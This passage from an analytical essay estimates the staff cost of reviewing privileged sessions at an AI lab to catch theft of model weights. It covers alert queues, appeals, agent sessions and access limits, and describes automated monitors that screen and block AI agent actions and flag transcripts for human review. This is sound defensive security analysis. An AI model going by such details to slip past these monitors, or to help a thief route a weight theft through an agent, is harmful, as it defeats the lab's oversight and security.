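Reviewers would be busier during the day, when most researchers work, than annual averages show. Ten alerts at 45 minutes each take seven and a half hours, so if they all arrived within an eight-hour day, one reviewer would be busy 94% of the time, and most alerts would have to wait. A second daytime reviewer would add 1.3 FTE. Even then, if alerts arrived at random, roughly three in ten would arrive while both reviewers were busy.

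A cheaper option is to hold a suspicious transfer until somebody has judged it. A reviewer who comes in the next morning can then still prevent a theft, provided the program flagged the transfer in time. The drawback is that researchers have to wait. If each of the 2,300 false alerts delayed someone's work by half a day, the lab would lose 1,150 working days, or five researcher-years. Staffing the reviewer's seat round the clock would add about the same amount of staff time to the 1.2 FTE for daytime review. Researchers can usually do something else while they wait, so the real loss would be smaller, but a delay the night before a deadline could be much worse.

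### Mistakes, appeals and supervision

Nearly all the people whose sessions get flagged have done nothing wrong, and clearing them properly takes time. Suppose reviewers refer 5% of flagged sessions, or 115 a year, for a second look. If an insider-risk investigator and a researcher each spend two hours on every session, this step takes 460 hours. Suppose 12 of these sessions lead to formal inquiries, and investigators, lawyers and the personnel department spend a combined 40 hours on each. If six of the researchers under investigation appeal, each appeal takes another 20 hours. The three steps take 1,060 hours in total.

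The people under inquiry also lose time. If all 12 lost access for ten working days, the lab would lose about half a researcher-year. The harm a wrong accusation does to the person's reputation, or to the lab if the person resigns, is harder to estimate. At Anthropic's average staff cost, including stock, one unnecessary resignation that left a job vacant for six months would lose the lab about $650,000 worth of work.

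Somebody also has to supervise the reviewers and check that they do not misuse recordings of unreleased research. This would take at least a quarter of a manager's time. At the Bureau of Labor Statistics' median annual wage of $175,140 for computer and information systems managers, that costs about $44,000, or more at a frontier lab.

A complete programme with next-day review might therefore look like this:

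| Work | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Judging 2,300 flagged sessions | 1,725 |
| Watching a random 2% of sessions at four times normal speed | 2,300 |
| Staging 50 test sessions, at eight hours each, and reviewing them | 440 |
| Second looks, inquiries and appeals | 1,060 |
| Supervision | 350 |
| **Total** | **5,875 (4.2 FTE)** |

The programme would cost about $1.9 million a year without stock, or $5.4 million with it. The random sample takes the most time and adds almost nothing to the chance of catching any particular theft, but the lab needs it to check what the program misses.

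With one seat staffed round the clock, the same reviewers could handle alerts and watch the random sample in between. The second looks, the test sessions and half a manager's time bring the total to about 7.8 FTE, or $3.6 million a year excluding stock.

### What labs have recently moved into security

Both leading American labs have recently shown that they can find far more people than this when they decide security is urgent. From April 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. At the average cost without stock, employing 150 people costs $69 million a year. The four-person review team would be less than 3% of that group, and the 82 people needed to watch everything would be a little over half.

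OpenAI's executive in charge of product development reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August, according to one person cited in a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. The report does not give the number of engineers.

These projects were temporary. Anthropic's teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their previous work, and most had done so by early summer. They were making improvements, such as isolating computing clusters, that keep working after the engineers leave. Review is daily work, and an engineer willing to rebuild a network for three months may not want to read colleagues' notebooks for three years. Still, a lab that can reassign 150 people could probably staff a team of eight reviewers.

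### Sessions run by AI agents

Review needs far more staff if AI agents have the same access as researchers. According to published Anthropic figures reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, roughly 30,000 agents at a time were working on research and engineering tasks on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. If that many ran all day, they would log 720,000 hours, compared with 460,000 hours in a whole year for the example lab's researchers. Watching that one day of work at four times normal speed would take 129 people a full year.

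Much of this work probably doesn't involve model weights, so most of it would not count as privileged. But even if only 1% of it were privileged, the agents would log 2.6 million privileged hours a year, nearly six times as many as the example lab's researchers.

Employees cannot read everything their own agents write, either. According to Financial Express, the Anthropic Institute estimates that engineering and research employees would need 424 hours a week to read all the output of their interactive sessions with Claude, the company's model. The figure appears to be per employee, which would exceed the 168 hours in a week. Two of the study's four authors are economists at Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, and the study uses the company's internal data.

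In Anthropic's research organisations, agents worked 19 hours for every hour worked by the employees directing them. If the same ratio held for privileged sessions at the example lab, there would be 4.6 million sessions a year instead of 230,000. A program with a 1% false-positive rate would raise 46,000 false alerts, and judging them would take 25 FTE. To keep the human work at 1.2 FTE, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.05%.

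Anthropic handles the volume by having software do nearly all of the review. A monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also reports that the monitor examined more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. That is at least 21,000 blocked actions. Mint describes a separate system that analyses transcripts afterwards. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review and sends about 50 of the highest-priority cases to people.

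Reviewing 50 cases a week at 45 minutes each would take 1.4 full-time reviewers, slightly more than the example lab needs for its alerts. Judging all 100,000 flagged transcripts by hand would take about 2,800 reviewers, more than half of Anthropic's present workforce. The second automated review avoids almost all of that work, but the published figures do not show how many serious cases are among the other 99,950.

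Automatic blocking also suits agents better than people. If the monitor wrongly blocks an agent, the agent can try another approach or ask its user. Researchers may complain, look for a way round the control or leave if it repeatedly blocks their work.

At this scale, the lab would pay more for computing than for reviewers. If 30,000 agents ran all year, their work would fill about 131 million two-hour sessions. Reading them at $1.10 each, the higher price assumed earlier, would cost $145 million. That is still modest compared with the value of what Anthropic's agents consume. In *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Rai reports that in April 2026 the value of the company's internal Claude use, at the prices customers pay, overtook its monthly personnel expenses excluding stock. Those expenses were about $204 million a month in the latest quarter. If internal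 use has stayed above that level, it is worth at least $2.4 billion a year, and reading every session would add about 6%.

A lab that reviews researchers but not their agents leaves a gap, because a thief could ask an agent to collect the files and the notebook log might contain only the request. The reviewer would also need the agent's transcript, linked to the session of the person who started the agent.

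### Fewer sessions instead of more reviewers

Every session that does not happen needs no review. The lab could give fewer people access, make access expire when a project ends, or have researchers submit jobs to a system that holds the weights and returns only the results. The table shows how each change would affect the work of watching everything, and how much more a fixed budget of 4,600 random reviews would catch:

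| Change | Sessions a year | FTE to watch everything at four times normal speed | Chance that 4,600 random reviews catch at least one of ten bad sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 230,000 | 82 | 13% |
| Access for 100 researchers instead of 500 | 46,000 | 16 | 52% |
| Access for all 500, but only 60 days a year each | 60,000 | 21 | 42% |
| Submitted jobs replace 80% of sessions | 46,000 | 16 | 52% |
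| Access for 100 researchers, 60 days a year each | 12,000 | 4.3 | 96% |

In the last row, people could watch every session for about the cost of alert-based review. The lab would no longer depend on software to choose the right sessions, although its reviewers might still miss 30% of the bad ones. The table also holds the number of bad sessions at ten, but with fewer people able to reach the weights, there would probably be fewer attempts, and some would move to places the lab does not record.

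Anthropic has done some of this. It has cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, though it doesn't say by how many. It has also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so a thief would need an approved connection to get data out. Transfers to new outside addresses should then be rare enough for a person to check each one.

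Other plans would give more people access. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic intends to embed outside evaluators with access to systems and data comparable to its own employees'. That may make the company easier to oversee, but if the access includes model weights, somebody would have to review the evaluators' sessions too.

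Restricting access slows researchers down, and the time they lose can easily exceed the time spent on review. If the new rules slowed each of the example lab's 500 researchers by ten minutes a day, the lab would lose 19,200 hours a year, more than three times what the four-person review programme takes. Even three minutes a day would add up to as many hours as the programme takes. So for a lab that already relies on alerts, the main reason to restrict access would be to prevent thefts and catch more of those that happen, rather than to save on reviewers.

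Competition makes AI labs especially reluctant to lose time. The Indian Express reports that Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". According to the same report, anybody with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security, that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the main repository contains no model weights.

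Some access restrictions delay work much more than others. Removing access from people who never use it causes almost no delay. Time-limited access requires people to write and approve requests. If each of the 500 researchers made four requests a year and an approver spent 15 minutes on each, approval would take 500 hours. Researchers would lose more time waiting, since half a day's delay per request adds up to 1,000 working days, or more than four researcher-years. In return, every session would have a stated purpose and an end date that the reviewer could check the work against.

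Submitted jobs suit routine work, such as running the same test on forty checkpoints, but they are inconvenient for exploration. In the notebook example, the researcher ran one cell nine times with small changes, and a five-minute wait for each run would have added 45 minutes. However, the lab can review the code before it runs and limit what each job returns. If each job could return no more than ten megabytes, a thief would need 800 jobs to take the eight gigabytes of tensors from the notebook example, which would give a reviewer 800 chances to notice.

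Administrators still have to run the job system, approve requests and repair the servers that hold the weights. They could copy a model without submitting a job, so their sessions are the ones to review in full.
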